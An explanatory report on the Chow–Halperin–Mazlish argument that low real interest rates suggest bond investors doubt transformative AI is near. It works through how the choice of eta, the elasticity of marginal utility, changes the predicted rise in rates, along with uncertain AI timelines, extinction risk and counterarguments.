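# Eta in the Chow–Halperin–Mazlish argument that real interest rates reveal AI expectations

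## What is the argument, and what does eta do in it?

The Chow–Halperin–Mazlish argument is an attempt to infer investors' expectations about artificial intelligence from the interest rates on government bonds. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, of Stanford, MIT and Oxford, published it online on 10 January 2023 in a post titled *AGI and the EMH*. The initials stand for artificial general intelligence and the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reasoned that people who expected AI to transform the world within a few decades would save less and borrow more today, whether they expected it to make them rich or to kill them. With few people willing to lend, long-term interest rates would be high even after adjusting for inflation, but they were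 low when the post was published.

On this argument, either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years and bond investors have it about right, or it may well come sooner and they are badly wrong. In the second case, anyone who recognises the mistake can profit by betting that rates will rise or by borrowing while they are low. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish leaned towards the first reading because they took market efficiency as a reasonable starting assumption. Their strongest claim was that investors were "decisively rejecting" arrival within ten years. For 30 to 50 years, they said only that investors did not seem to place particularly high odds on it. They offered the argument as one model among several that a forecaster should consult.

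The part of the argument about getting rich depends on eta (η), a number that measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The part about extinction depends on a different term instead.

### Real interest rates

A real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. A lender who earns 4% and expects prices to rise by 2.5% expects to be able to buy about 1.5% more at the end of the year. Nobody observes expected inflation directly, so economists often estimate it from past inflation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish 2023), the draft paper that grew out of the post, gives an example of how inaccurate this can be. In September 2023, US prices had risen 3.7% over the previous year, while professional forecasters expected 2.7% for the year ahead. Using past inflation instead of the forecast lowers the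 estimated real rate by one percentage point.

Inflation-linked bonds avoid this problem. The government raises the payments on them in line with a price index, so the yield is already a real rate. The United States has issued them since 1997, and the British data go back to 1985. Their yields are still an imperfect measure, because investors also want compensation for the risk that rates will move and for holding a bond that is harder to sell. The post uses the raw yields anyway. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses statistical models to remove these premiums, which makes sense because it studies movements of a fraction of a point. Explosive growth would raise rates by far more than that.

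### From one person's choice to the Ramsey rule

Suppose someone consumes $50,000 worth of goods this year, expects to consume $65,000 worth next year, 30% more, and is deciding whether to lend a dollar. If they lend it, they give up the satisfaction one more dollar of consumption would bring today, which economists call marginal utility. In return they get 1 + r dollars next year, where r is the real interest rate. Each of those dollars is worth less to them than a dollar today, partly because they expect to be richer by then and partly because they discount the future at a rate ρ, which reflects both impatience and the chance that they won't be alive to spend the money.

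If the gain from lending exceeds the cost, the person should lend more. Doing so lowers their consumption this year and raises it next year, which narrows the gap. If the gain falls short, they should lend less, or borrow. They have no reason to change their plan once the two are equal:

u′(C₀) = (1 + r) × u′(C₁) / (1 + ρ)

Here C₀ and C₁ are consumption this year and next, and u′ is marginal utility. This is the Euler equation, the condition for optimal saving, in the simple case where the person knows next year's consumption for certain. The general form replaces u′(C₁) with its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

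To calculate r from this, we need to know how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises. η, the elasticity of marginal utility of consumption, is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit of consumption falls when consumption rises by 1%. Economists usually assume that η is the same for rich and poor, which makes marginal utility proportional to C to the power −η. Doubling someone's consumption then halves the value to them of an extra dollar if η = 1, and cuts it to a quarter if η = 2.

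If consumption grows at rate g, so that C₁ = (1 + g) × C₀, the Euler equation becomes

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^η

and taking logarithms, with ln(1 + x) roughly equal to x for small x, gives the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + ηg

The rule is exact when interest and growth compound continuously, and close enough here when they compound once a year. With η = 1 and ρ = 1%, the person in the example values a dollar next year at 1/1.3, or 77 cents, and discounting lowers that to 76 cents. They will lend a dollar only if they get back at least $1.31.

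So far we have treated r as something one person takes as given. But a whole economy cannot bring next year's output forward, and every borrower needs a lender. If everyone expects to be 30% richer next year and the interest rate is 3%, nearly everyone wants to borrow, so the rate has to rise until people are content to consume what is available each year. For this step, Chow and colleagues assume in the draft, for simplicity, that the path of consumption does not adjust, which leaves out investment. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview, Halperin adds that companies borrowing heavily to build data centres also push rates up.

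### One number, two jobs

The Ramsey rule can be rearranged to give planned consumption growth as (r − ρ)/η. A one-point rise in the interest rate therefore raises planned growth by 1/η points a year, as people shift spending towards the future. This responsiveness is called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), and in the standard model it equals 1/η. Someone with a high η dislikes uneven consumption and needs a high interest rate to postpone spending.

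η also measures aversion to risk. Suppose a coin toss will either double a person's consumption or halve it. With η = 1, they are indifferent between the toss and keeping their current consumption. With η = 2, they would accept a guaranteed cut of up to 20% to avoid the toss. η measures both attitudes because the model uses the same curve to add up satisfaction across years and across possible outcomes. A person who dislikes having a rich year followed by a poor one therefore dislikes a gamble between rich and poor to the same degree.

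A real person might hate gambles but not mind waiting. The restriction matters in practice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs faster growth against extinction risk. Its conclusions are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, and its model cannot vary risk aversion without also varying intertemporal substitution.

In models with recursive preferences, each attitude has its own number. Chow and colleagues cite work by Flynn, Schmidt and Toda showing that in these models it is still the EIS, suitably defined, that links growth to interest rates. The η in ηg is therefore best read as 1/EIS. We can use evidence on how people handle gambles to estimate η only if the standard model is right to treat the two attitudes as one.

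In the post, σ stands for what this report calls η, but in the November 2023 draft it stands for the EIS, which is 1/η. The main example sets σ to 1, where the two are equal, so it doesn't show the difference. But raising σ from 1 to 2 doubles the effect of growth on interest rates in the post's formula and halves it in the draft's.

### The first calculation

Chow and colleagues use "transformative AI" informally to mean AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Their draft gives two sharper definitions for calculation. Aligned transformative AI, which acts in line with human values, is technology that causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year. Unaligned AI is technology that causes human extinction. The 30% figure, roughly ten times the usual rate, comes from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who used it as the threshold for "explosive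 growth". Chow and colleagues call such numbers rough approximations.

These outcomes are extreme. An AI boom that raised growth from 2% to 5% would be enormous by historical standards, but it would not count as one of them. Halperin says in the Mercatus Center interview that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to infer from interest rates.

The first calculation in the post takes ρ = 1% and η = 1 and assumes that people know future growth with certainty. At 2% growth the Ramsey rule gives

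r = 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%

and at 30% growth it gives

r = 1% + 1 × 30% = 31%.

Nearly all of the 31% comes from the product ηg, so the result is only as good as the choice of η = 1.

Chow and colleagues compare this with the real rates governments were paying. The real rate on 30-year US bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero as recently as March. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%, so buyers accepted losing purchasing power every year until it matured. In the paper's data, real rates had never gone above 5%.

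The gap between 31% and 1.6% somewhat overstates the case. In the rule, r is the rate over some horizon and g is average growth over the same horizon, so 31% is the right benchmark for a 30-year bond only if explosive growth starts immediately. If investors were instead sure of 2% growth for twenty years and 30% for the next ten, average growth would be a little over 11% and the rule would put the 30-year rate at about 12%, still far above anything in the data. The date is also uncertain, and when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish allow for that, the predicted rise shrinks to a few percentage points.

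A second reason not to take the levels literally is that the simple rule predicts real rates that are too high even in a world without AI. With the same ρ and η, the British bond implies that investors expected consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year for fifty years, which presumably none of them did. The US rate of 1.6% implies growth of 0.6%, which is also too low. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this known problem and attribute it to factors the model omits, such as precautionary saving, the extra saving people do because the future is uncertain. Their argument therefore depends on the size of the change that AI would bring, and on the hope that whatever lowers the level of rates would not also offset the change.

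### From post to paper

The post was informal. Its evidence that growth and real rates move together was mainly scatter plots for four countries, with no statistical tests. The draft of 1 November 2023 added regressions using professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, and considered several families of economic model instead of one. It also concluded, more cautiously, that monitoring real interest rates is "a promising framework for forecasting AI timelines". By December 2024 the paper had its present title, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*.

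The latest version dates from June 2026, and the central claim has not changed. As Christensen and Rudebusch summarise it, rapid growth from advanced AI and existential risk from it would each raise long-term real rates, because people smooth their consumption over time. Halperin still drew the original conclusion in the Mercatus Center interview, recorded on 31 March 2026. The 30-year US real rate had by then reached 2.75%, its highest in 20 to 25 years, but he regarded that as within the historical range and far below what explosive growth would imply.

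The authors have weakened their claim for the growth half of the argument. In the post they wrote that explosive growth would cause high real rates "under every mainstream economic model". In the draft they claimed only that growth raises real rates if it lowers the marginal utility of consumption. The 2026 version still includes the exceptions. Its appendix covers models in which growth expectations can rise while real rates stay flat or fall, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, a study of bond yields by Andrews and Farboodi (2025, revised July 2026). In one group of models, people care mainly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, so a boom that lifts all of them equally leaves an extra dollar as valuable as before. In another, a stream of new goods keeps giving people something worth spending an extra dollar on. A 30% growth rate would then do little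 to interest rates, because the fall in marginal utility that η measures would not happen.

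## How much does the choice of eta change the predicted rise?

If investors were certain about future growth, real rates would rise by η times the rise in growth. If growth jumped from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise by 28 percentage points at η = 1, the value used in the post, 14 at η = 0.5, 42 at η = 1.5 and 56 at η = 2. Even 14 points is nearly three times the highest real rate in the post's data, so under certainty, no value of η in this range is consistent with bond investors expecting explosive growth.

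The choice of η does more damage when the inference runs from an interest rate to a growth forecast. A real rate one point higher implies 2 points more growth at η = 0.5, but only half a point at η = 2. Christensen and Rudebusch report that many estimates of the US natural rate, the short-term real rate once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one point since 2020. If expected growth were behind all of that, η = 0.5 would mean that investors foresee growth of around 4% instead of 2%, and η = 2 would mean an improvement that most people would hardly notice. (The same conversion underlies Andrews and Farboodi's estimate of how AI model releases change expected growth. It assumes a value of 2, and would double at 1.)

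Growth may not explain any of the increase in real rates. Christensen and Rudebusch found that AI news does not explain it, and Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, show that real rates can also move because of changes in risk or in "pure discounting", which is unrelated to growth.

In the post, Chow and colleagues also inferred expected growth from real rates without choosing η, by fitting a line to past real rates and the growth that followed. The line gave a forecast of 2.6% growth a year for the US, where the 10-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and 0.7% for Britain, where the rate was −0.2%. Forecast growth therefore rose by about one point for each point of interest, as if η were close to 1, though they said that this was taking the fit "far too seriously".

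### When nobody knows the date

Chow and colleagues also built a version of the model in which the date is uncertain, and this is the version to compare with actual bond yields.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set the chance of transformative AI arriving in any given year at 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052, smoothing a 2022 forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. They assumed a 15% chance that the AI, if it arrives, is misaligned and everyone dies, based on the median estimate of the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. Otherwise, growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30% and stays there. As before, ρ is 1% and η is 1.

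To get an interest rate from this, take a bond that pays one unit of consumption in T years. Its price today is

P = e^(−ρT) × E[(C_T / C₀)^(−η)]

where E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability, and futures in which humanity is extinct count as zero. The interest rate is the yearly return that this price implies, −ln(P)/T. With no chance of transformative AI, the 30-year rate comes out at 2.8%. With Cotra's probabilities it comes out at 5.9%, about 3 points higher.

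The predicted rise depends heavily on the timeline. Cotra's probabilities imply a 45% chance of arrival by 2043. If that chance is 20%, the 30-year rate rises by only 1.1 points, and if it is 10%, by half a point. A 50% chance by 2032, with the same yearly chance afterwards, gives a rise of 6.5 points, and a 50% chance by 2027 gives 13.0. The claim that investors were rejecting arrival within ten years is based on these last two results.

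### Why there is a ceiling

η matters much less in this version. Suppose aligned AI arrives ten years before the bond matures. At 30% a year, consumption grows about fourteenfold in that time. An extra dollar is then worth 7 cents to its owner by the standards of the day AI arrived if η = 1, and about half a cent if η = 2. Either way, this future contributes almost nothing to the price of the bond. Raising η further only makes a negligible contribution smaller still.

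What keeps the bond valuable is the chance that transformative AI hasn't arrived by the time it pays out, which is about 37% under the post's assumptions. The worst that AI can do to the price is to wipe out the value of the bond in the other 63% of futures. The price would then fall to 37% of what it would be without AI, which over 30 years amounts to an extra 3.3% a year. The rise in the interest rate therefore cannot exceed roughly the average yearly chance of arrival, whatever η is. (This is also why it makes so little difference in the model whether AI kills people or enriches them.)

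The table repeats the calculation for other values of η, keeping the rest of the post's inputs. Rises are in percentage points.

| η | 30-year real rate without AI | Rise if growth jumps from 2% to 30% now, for certain | Rise with Cotra's timelines | Rise with a 50% chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 14 | 2.4 | 9 |
| 1 | 2.8% | 28 | 2.9 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 3.7% | 42 | 3.0 | 13 |
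| 2 | 4.6% | 56 | 3.1 | 13 |

The last two columns use continuous compounding. Yearly compounding gives slightly higher numbers, closer to the post's 3.1 and 13.0. The ceilings are 3.3 points for Cotra's timelines and about 14 points for the five-year timelines.

Quadrupling η from 0.5 to 2 quadruples the rise when growth is certain, but increases it by less than a third with Cotra's timelines. The assumed growth rate also matters little with those timelines. If aligned AI brought 60% growth instead of 30%, the rise at η = 1 would be 3.1 percentage points instead of 2.9. Long-term rates in this model are therefore some evidence of how likely investors think a transformation is, but very little evidence of how large they expect it to be.

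The choice of η makes little difference only if the transformation is extreme enough to make an extra dollar nearly worthless. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin says that growth above 10% would also push rates up a lot. With Cotra's timelines and 10% growth, η matters again, and the predicted rise is 1.3 percentage points at η = 0.5, 1.9 at η = 1 and 2.5 at η = 2.

For the kind of AI boom most economists have in mind, raising η from 0.5 to 2 quadruples the predicted rise in real rates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records. The median respondent in each group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expected only about 4%. If investors switched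 from expecting 2.5% growth to expecting 4% with certainty, real rates would rise by 0.75 points at η = 0.5 and by 3 points at η = 2. A rise of 0.75 points would be hard to distinguish from other movements in bond yields.

η doesn't settle the matter alone, even in this middle range. In a 2026 working paper, Wachter and Wachter model an AI boom in which expected long-term growth is about 7% a year. They set the EIS to 1, which corresponds to η = 1, so with certainty the real rate should rise by around 5 points. In their model it rises by about half a point, presumably because the growth they forecast is risky enough to cause a lot of precautionary saving.

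### Which η fits the bond market?

One way to choose η is to compare the rate the model predicts without AI with the actual rate, which was 1.6% at the end of 2022. The model's prediction was close at η = 0.5, at 1.9%, but 3 percentage points too high at η = 2, at 4.6%. Raising η to strengthen the growth argument therefore makes the model's prediction without AI less accurate.

This test is weak because its result changes with the date. By 31 March 2026 the 30-year rate was 2.75%, almost exactly what the model gives for η = 1 and no AI. At η = 0.5, the model's no-AI rate is nearly a percentage point lower, and that difference could be due to AI. It would be rash to conclude anything from this, since the model leaves out forces that lower real rates by an unknown amount.

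Some of those forces may affect only the level of the real rate. In their draft, Chow and colleagues describe a model by the economist Iván Werning in which people cannot insure themselves against losing income, so they save more, which lowers the real rate by a fixed amount. Each point of growth still adds η points to the rate, provided that people's individual risks don't grow or shrink with the economy. If the world works roughly this way, a model that predicts the wrong level can still predict the right change, but we need some other way to estimate η.

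### What the data say about η

The obvious way to estimate η is to measure how much real rates move when growth expectations move. In their draft, Chow and colleagues regressed 10-year real rates on professional forecasters' 10-year growth expectations, adjusting for the risk of government default. In the standard model, the slope equals η as long as nothing else moves expected growth and interest rates together.

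Chow, Halperin and Mazlish rely mostly on changes over time, because their estimates of the level of real rates are imprecise. Across twelve regressions, the slopes range from about 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53. The regressions they consider least noisy compare five-year changes in real rates with five-year changes in expected consumption growth, and give a slope of 0.63 for inflation-linked bonds and 0.82 for ordinary bonds after subtracting forecast inflation. Andrews and Farboodi report that the June 2026 version of the paper still finds that real rates are higher where expected or realised growth is higher.

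An average of 0.53 is about half the value the post used. Using it would cut the predicted rise from 28 percentage points to 15 under certainty, but only from 2.9 to 2.5 with Cotra's timelines. The true value could well be higher, because errors in measuring growth expectations tend to bias a slope like this towards zero. Chow and colleagues have little confidence in any specific estimate and take the results mainly as evidence that the slope is positive.

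That evidence has limits. Expected growth explains at most 10% of the variation in the changes in real rates. The 2023 draft also doesn't finish its test of causation, which was going to use announcements of new patents as a source of growth news. To avoid outliers, the draft leaves out cases where expected GDP growth moved by more than half a point between surveys. Most slopes stay significant when those cases are included, but nothing in the sample is close to a 28-point jump, so the argument has to rely on theory for a change that large.

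Several earlier studies found little link between growth and real rates, or even a negative one. In one of them, summarised in Econbrowser's *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (2015), Hamilton, Harris, Hatzius and West concluded that people's discount rates, financial regulation, inflation trends, bubbles and cyclical headwinds had important effects on the average real rate in a given decade. Another such study, Lunsford and West's *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of US Safe Real Rates*, finds that US real rates move with growth in total hours worked and with the age of the population. For example, real rates tend to be lower when more people are between 40 and 64.

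Chow and colleagues reply that these studies estimate expected inflation from past inflation, and that studies of short-term rates mix two effects with opposite signs. When a central bank pushes real rates above their natural level, it slows the economy, so over a few years high rates go with low growth. Over decades, wages and prices adjust and this effect fades, leaving the positive effect of growth on rates. Both points are good reasons to prefer long-term bonds and inflation forecasts. They explain why earlier researchers might have missed a link, but the link that Chow and colleagues find with better data is still loose.

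Studies of individual behaviour can give very different answers. Chow and colleagues cite work by Michael Best and co-authors on British mortgages, where the interest rate on the whole loan jumps once the loan passes certain fractions of the house's value. Borrowers who are willing to shift spending between years should cut their loans to stay below a threshold. From how many did so, and by how much, Best and co-authors estimate an EIS of only 0.1, which means η = 10.

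If we take that number literally, the Ramsey rule gives a real interest rate of 19% in a world without AI. The number clearly doesn't suit this model, either because homeowners near a lending threshold are unlike the people who set bond prices or because the model uses one number for too many purposes. According to the draft, economists mostly set the EIS between 0.2 and 2, so η is between 0.5 and 5. Macroeconomists tend to choose an EIS below 1 and finance researchers one above 1.

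Estimates of η range from 0.2, the lowest of the regression slopes, to 10. Under certainty, the predicted rise ranges from about 6 to 280 percentage points, which is too wide a range to be useful. With Cotra's timelines, it ranges from 1.6 to 3.3 points. The version of the argument that includes uncertainty is therefore much easier to defend, because a fiftyfold difference in η only about doubles the predicted rise.

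### Does an extra dollar lose its value?

All of these calculations assume that people who consume more get less out of an extra dollar. Nicholas Decker disputes this in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* He points out that growth consists partly of more goods and partly of better ones. Televisions, for example, have become cheaper and much better. If AI greatly improved what people can buy without changing prices, Decker argues, a dollar would bring more satisfaction in the future than today. People would then want to save more, and falling interest rates could be a sign that AGI is coming.

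Whether this follows depends on η again. Suppose a person spends x dollars on goods of quality q and cares about the product of the two. In the standard model, the value of an extra dollar is then proportional to

q^(1−η) × x^(−η)

When goods improve, each dollar buys something better, but people are also better off, so they need an extra dollar less. At η = 0.5 the first effect is stronger, and doubling quality makes a dollar worth 41% more. At η = 1 the two effects cancel out. At η = 2 doubling quality halves the value of a dollar, and Decker's conclusion fails. If statisticians count better quality as a lower price, though, an inflation-linked bond pays out fewer dollars as goods improve, and the Ramsey rule applies as before. Decker's argument therefore needs a low η and improvements that the price index misses. It can't be dismissed, because the regressions suggest a low η.

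Entirely new goods pose a harder problem. They are one of the exceptions that Chow and colleagues concede, based on work by the economist Philip Trammell. A fifth television adds little to anyone's life, but the first dose of a drug that adds ten healthy years would be worth saving for. AI could plausibly lead to such goods, and in the Mercatus Center interview Halperin hopes for "big biomedical progress" and "all sorts of new consumer goods".

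The other exception is that people may care mainly about how they compare with everyone else. In the draft, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add the reply that rapid growth would still raise rates as long as people also care to some extent about their absolute level of consumption. This reply is right that rates would rise, but it doesn't show by how much.

Suppose we change the model so that a tenth of an extra dollar's value to people today remains however rich they become, because there is always something new to buy or someone to keep up with. The rest falls as consumption grows, as it would with η = 1. If 30% growth were certain to start now, the 30-year rate would then rise by about 6 points instead of 28. With Cotra's timelines, the rise would shrink only from 2.9 points to 2.3.

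In the uncertain version, a modest amount of status-seeking or novelty therefore still leaves a sizable rise in rates, but a large amount does not. If an extra dollar after the growth is worth half what it is worth today, the predicted rise falls to about 1 point. If it is worth just as much as today, growth has no effect on rates, and the chance of extinction adds only 0.3 points.

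## Which AI risks would raise rates, and which would lower them?

Extinction risk enters the Ramsey rule through ρ, which includes the chance of dying. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that everyone dies. A bond maturing next year is then worth about 1% less to a buyer, who might not be alive to collect, so the interest rate has to be about one percentage point higher. The increase is the same at any η, because extinction leaves nobody to get richer or poorer.

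In an extreme example from Chow and colleagues, someone believes there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and otherwise expects the same income as this year. If the real interest rate is 0% and they borrow $10, they expect to repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance they won't be alive to repay it. They will want to borrow at any rate below 100%. At 100%, they owe $20 on the loan, or $10 on average, so they no longer expect to gain by borrowing.

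The predicted interest rate hardly depends on whether AI turns out to be aligned. In the post's full model, with uncertain timelines, raising the chance of misalignment from 0% to 100% raises the 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. At η = 1, explosive growth already makes a future dollar worth little, so extinction removes little value. The half-point gap comes mostly from futures in which AI arrives shortly before the bond matures, when people have not had time to get very rich. With continuous compounding, the gap is 1.1 points at η = 0.5 and 0.2 points at η = 2.

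*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) defines "bliss" as growth so fast that it ends material scarcity, and "doom" as extinction. In both cases it no longer matters how many assets anyone owns, so the two have identical effects on every asset price in the paper's model. Investors could switch from expecting one to expecting the other without moving bond yields.

The equivalence holds only if aligned AI would make growth extremely fast. At η = 1, if aligned AI raised growth to 5% instead of 30%, the post's timelines would raise the 30-year rate by 0.9 percentage points with no chance of misalignment and by 3.3 points if misalignment were certain. So if investors expect either a moderate boom or extinction, the rise in rates depends heavily on how likely they think extinction is.

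### Do people who expect to die save less?

Nobody has a good measure of how extinction risk has changed over time, so Chow and colleagues rely on studies of individuals whose life expectancy changed. Two of these are from Malawi. Baranov and Kohler compared places that received a new AIDS therapy at different times, and found that longer life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. Ciancio and co-authors ran an experiment in which they gave accurate information to people who underestimated their life expectancy, who then invested more in farming and livestock. The experiment better isolates the effect of expectations, because it changed what people believed without changing their health.

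Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to around 60. People who learned early that they carried the gene were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In a US survey, Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle found that people pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after adjusting for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and social background. Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found that when deaths in childbirth fell sharply in Sri Lanka between 1946 and 1953, years of education rose by 3% for each extra year of life expectancy.

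These results all support the mechanism, although much of the evidence concerns education and livestock, which are quite different from government bonds. A person who expects to die can still save for their children. Extinction would remove that motive too, so the effect on saving might be larger than these studies suggest. But as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, a fall in saving by some individuals need not raise interest rates across the economy.

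Fear of nuclear war affected whole populations, so it looks like a closer match, but Chow and colleagues gave conflicting accounts of the evidence. In the post, they wrote that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear conflict during the Cold War saved less. In the draft, they wrote that such people saved more, citing a 1990 survey of 431 Americans by Russett and Slemrod and studies of US saving over time, but noted that a comparison of 19 rich countries showed the opposite.

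The post seems to be right. Russett and Slemrod's title, *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, implies that fear went with less saving. The mistake may have come from the Doomsday Clock, which some of the other studies used to measure danger. Fewer minutes to midnight mean greater danger, so if saving rises with the number of minutes left, people save more when they are less afraid.

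Even so, these are correlations, and many people would probably survive a nuclear war. Someone might save less because they expected to die or because they expected the war to destroy their savings.

One reader of the post doubted that people who expect doom would borrow and spend. A losing card player does best to assume that the next cards will be good, because otherwise nothing the player does matters. On this view, people should plan for the futures in which they survive and have to repay their debts.

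The borrower in the post's example does take those futures into account. They know they will owe $20 if they survive, and they give that debt a weight of one half because they have a one-half chance of surviving. The card player can ignore the losing hands because only winning counts, but a person who enjoys this year has enjoyed it whether or not they die next year. The objection is stronger for people who care mainly about the long run, such as those saving for their descendants or for influence after AI arrives. For them, money spent today is wasted in either case. If such people own a large share of the world's wealth, extinction risk will raise rates by less than the model predicts.

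### Risks that people survive

The risk of a disaster that leaves people alive but poorer would instead lower interest rates. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone's consumption will double next year or fall by half. At η = 1, an extra dollar would be worth half as much as today in the good case and twice as much in the bad case, which averages out at 1.25 times as much. People therefore want to save more, and the interest rate falls, even though consumption rises by 25% on average. At η = 2, the dollar would be worth about 2.1 times as much on average, because its value in the bad case would be four times what it is today.

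For less extreme uncertainty, there is a simple formula. If growth in consumption varies from year to year in the familiar bell-shaped pattern, with average g and variance v, then

r = ρ + ηg − ½η²v

where g and v refer to growth in the logarithm of consumption. The last term represents precautionary saving. A higher η now works both ways, making average growth raise rates by more and uncertainty lower them by more. Because the last term contains η squared, uncertainty eventually wins.

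Suppose AI raises average growth by 3 points but also raises the standard deviation of growth (the square root of v) from 2% to 15%. Each year, growth would then have about a one in six chance of falling at least 15 points short of its average. The table shows the change in the real rate, in percentage points, for this case and for two others that each have a 1% chance of catastrophe every year.

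| η | 1% yearly chance of extinction | 1% yearly chance that everyone's consumption halves for good | 3 points more growth, with a standard deviation of 15% instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +1.0 | −0.4 | +1.2 |
| 1 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +1.9 |
| 2 | +1.0 | −3.0 | +1.6 |
| 3 | +1.0 | −6.8 | −0.9 |

In the last column, the effect turns negative at an η of about 2.7. Explosive growth is much harder to offset. At η = 2, the standard deviation would have to exceed 50% to cancel the effect of a jump in growth from 2% to 30%.

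Disasters that people survive can still lower rates. If misaligned AI in the post's full model permanently halved everyone's consumption instead of killing them, and growth then continued at its old pace, the predicted rise in the 30-year rate would shrink from 2.9 points to 1.6 at η = 1, and from 3.1 to 0.9 at η = 2. At η = 3, the rate would fall by 0.4 points instead of rising by 3.2.

This is a serious problem for the argument, because low rates are then compatible with short timelines if investors worry enough about terrible but survivable outcomes. Chow and colleagues did test a milder bad outcome, a 20% chance that the economy falls into permanent stagnation by 2053, and the 30-year rate still rose by 2.1 percentage points. But stagnation only stops people from getting richer, so a dollar never becomes worth more to them than it is today.

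This assumes that bonds still pay out after the disaster. If the government defaults completely, or if an AI takes control and human property rights no longer hold, bonds don't protect savers. A 1% yearly chance of such a disaster then raises the rate by about one percentage point, just as a 1% yearly chance of extinction would, even though everyone is still alive. It would therefore be useful to know which kind of catastrophe investors expect, but surveys don't always separate them. In the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Chow and colleagues cite, the median respondent gave a 10% chance to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

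Uncertainty about how large the gains from AI will be can hold rates down, even without any risk of disaster. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses spending on data centres to estimate how large a productivity boom technology companies expect. In its model, the AI sector's productivity has just risen by a factor of about 2.7, and for two years there is a 50% yearly chance of another jump of the same size. People have a lot to lose if no further jumps come, so they save more in case that happens.

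This helps explain why the real rate in their model rises by only half a point. Their choice of 3 for risk aversion and 1 for the EIS also helps explain it, because with those values growth raises rates fairly weakly while uncertainty lowers them strongly. In the model, AI has a much larger effect on the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, which rises by about 3 points.

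### When only some people gain

The argument so far assumes that AI affects everyone in the same way. If AI made a few thousand people in Silicon Valley very rich and left everyone else where they were, most people would have no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues reply that asset prices roughly reflect an average across investors weighted by wealth, so the desire of the rich to spend early would dominate. They also argue that growth of 30% a year would not be possible without benefits across the whole economy.

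Under ideal conditions, where everyone knows who will gain and can borrow and lend freely, the case is even stronger than the first reply suggests. Those who expect to lose will lend to those who expect to gain until everyone's consumption grows at the same rate. The interest rate then depends only on the economy's overall growth, so inequality doesn't affect it.

But people don't know who will gain, and they can't buy insurance against being left behind. Suppose the economy grows by 30% next year, but a random tenth of the population consumes five times as much as before and everyone else consumes 11% less. At η = 1 and ρ = 1%, people would accept an interest rate of −2%, compared with 31% if everyone shared the growth equally. At η = 2, they would accept −12%. The second reply is that growth this fast could not be so lopsided. That may be right over several decades, as cheap AI lowers the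 price of most things, but it is an assumption about wages, ownership and politics, and the Ramsey rule doesn't support it.

Kozliakov, Marin and Singh (2026), in *Can Models with Idiosyncratic Risk Solve the Equity Premium Puzzle?*, also provide some evidence against the first reply. They examined whose consumption explains the high return on shares relative to their risk. The consumption of households with fairly high incomes but little wealth explained 94% of it, at an EIS of 0.2. The consumption of the wealthiest households predicted that shares should return less than safe assets, when they actually return more. This evidence concerns shares, not government bonds, but it is a reason to doubt that the rich set prices by smoothing their consumption.

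Chow and colleagues' own draft also suggests that the rich may not be the ones who set the interest rate. It describes a model by Werning in which people cannot borrow and the rate depends on whoever most wants to save. If AI threatens jobs, this is likely to be a worker who expects to lose one. For a worker who expects their consumption to fall by 5% a year, a higher η lowers the real rate they would accept, from −4% at η = 1 to −9% at η = 2.

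Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model around such workers. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* reports from the abstract of his 2026 paper that, in the model, AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. According to Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*, people who live on wages and have no access to risky markets push the rate down. They expect to lose their income and cannot buy shares in the companies that will replace them, so they put as much as they can into safe assets.

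For people who do own shares, the extra return over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20% in Marginal Revolution's account, so investors as a group do not expect low returns. In a sense, the high return that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish predicted still exists, but it appears on shares instead of bonds and is mixed with compensation for risk. Bond yields fall slightly at every maturity, even if people expect companies to adopt AI very quickly, so looking at longer-term bonds doesn't solve the problem.

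Maresca (2025) argues in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* that fear of losing one's job can also raise interest rates. In this model, every household can invest. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human workers, and productivity growth rises from 1.8% to 30% a year. Workers' former wages then go to whoever controls the AI, and each household's share depends on how much capital it owns at that point. Households therefore race to accumulate capital beforehand.

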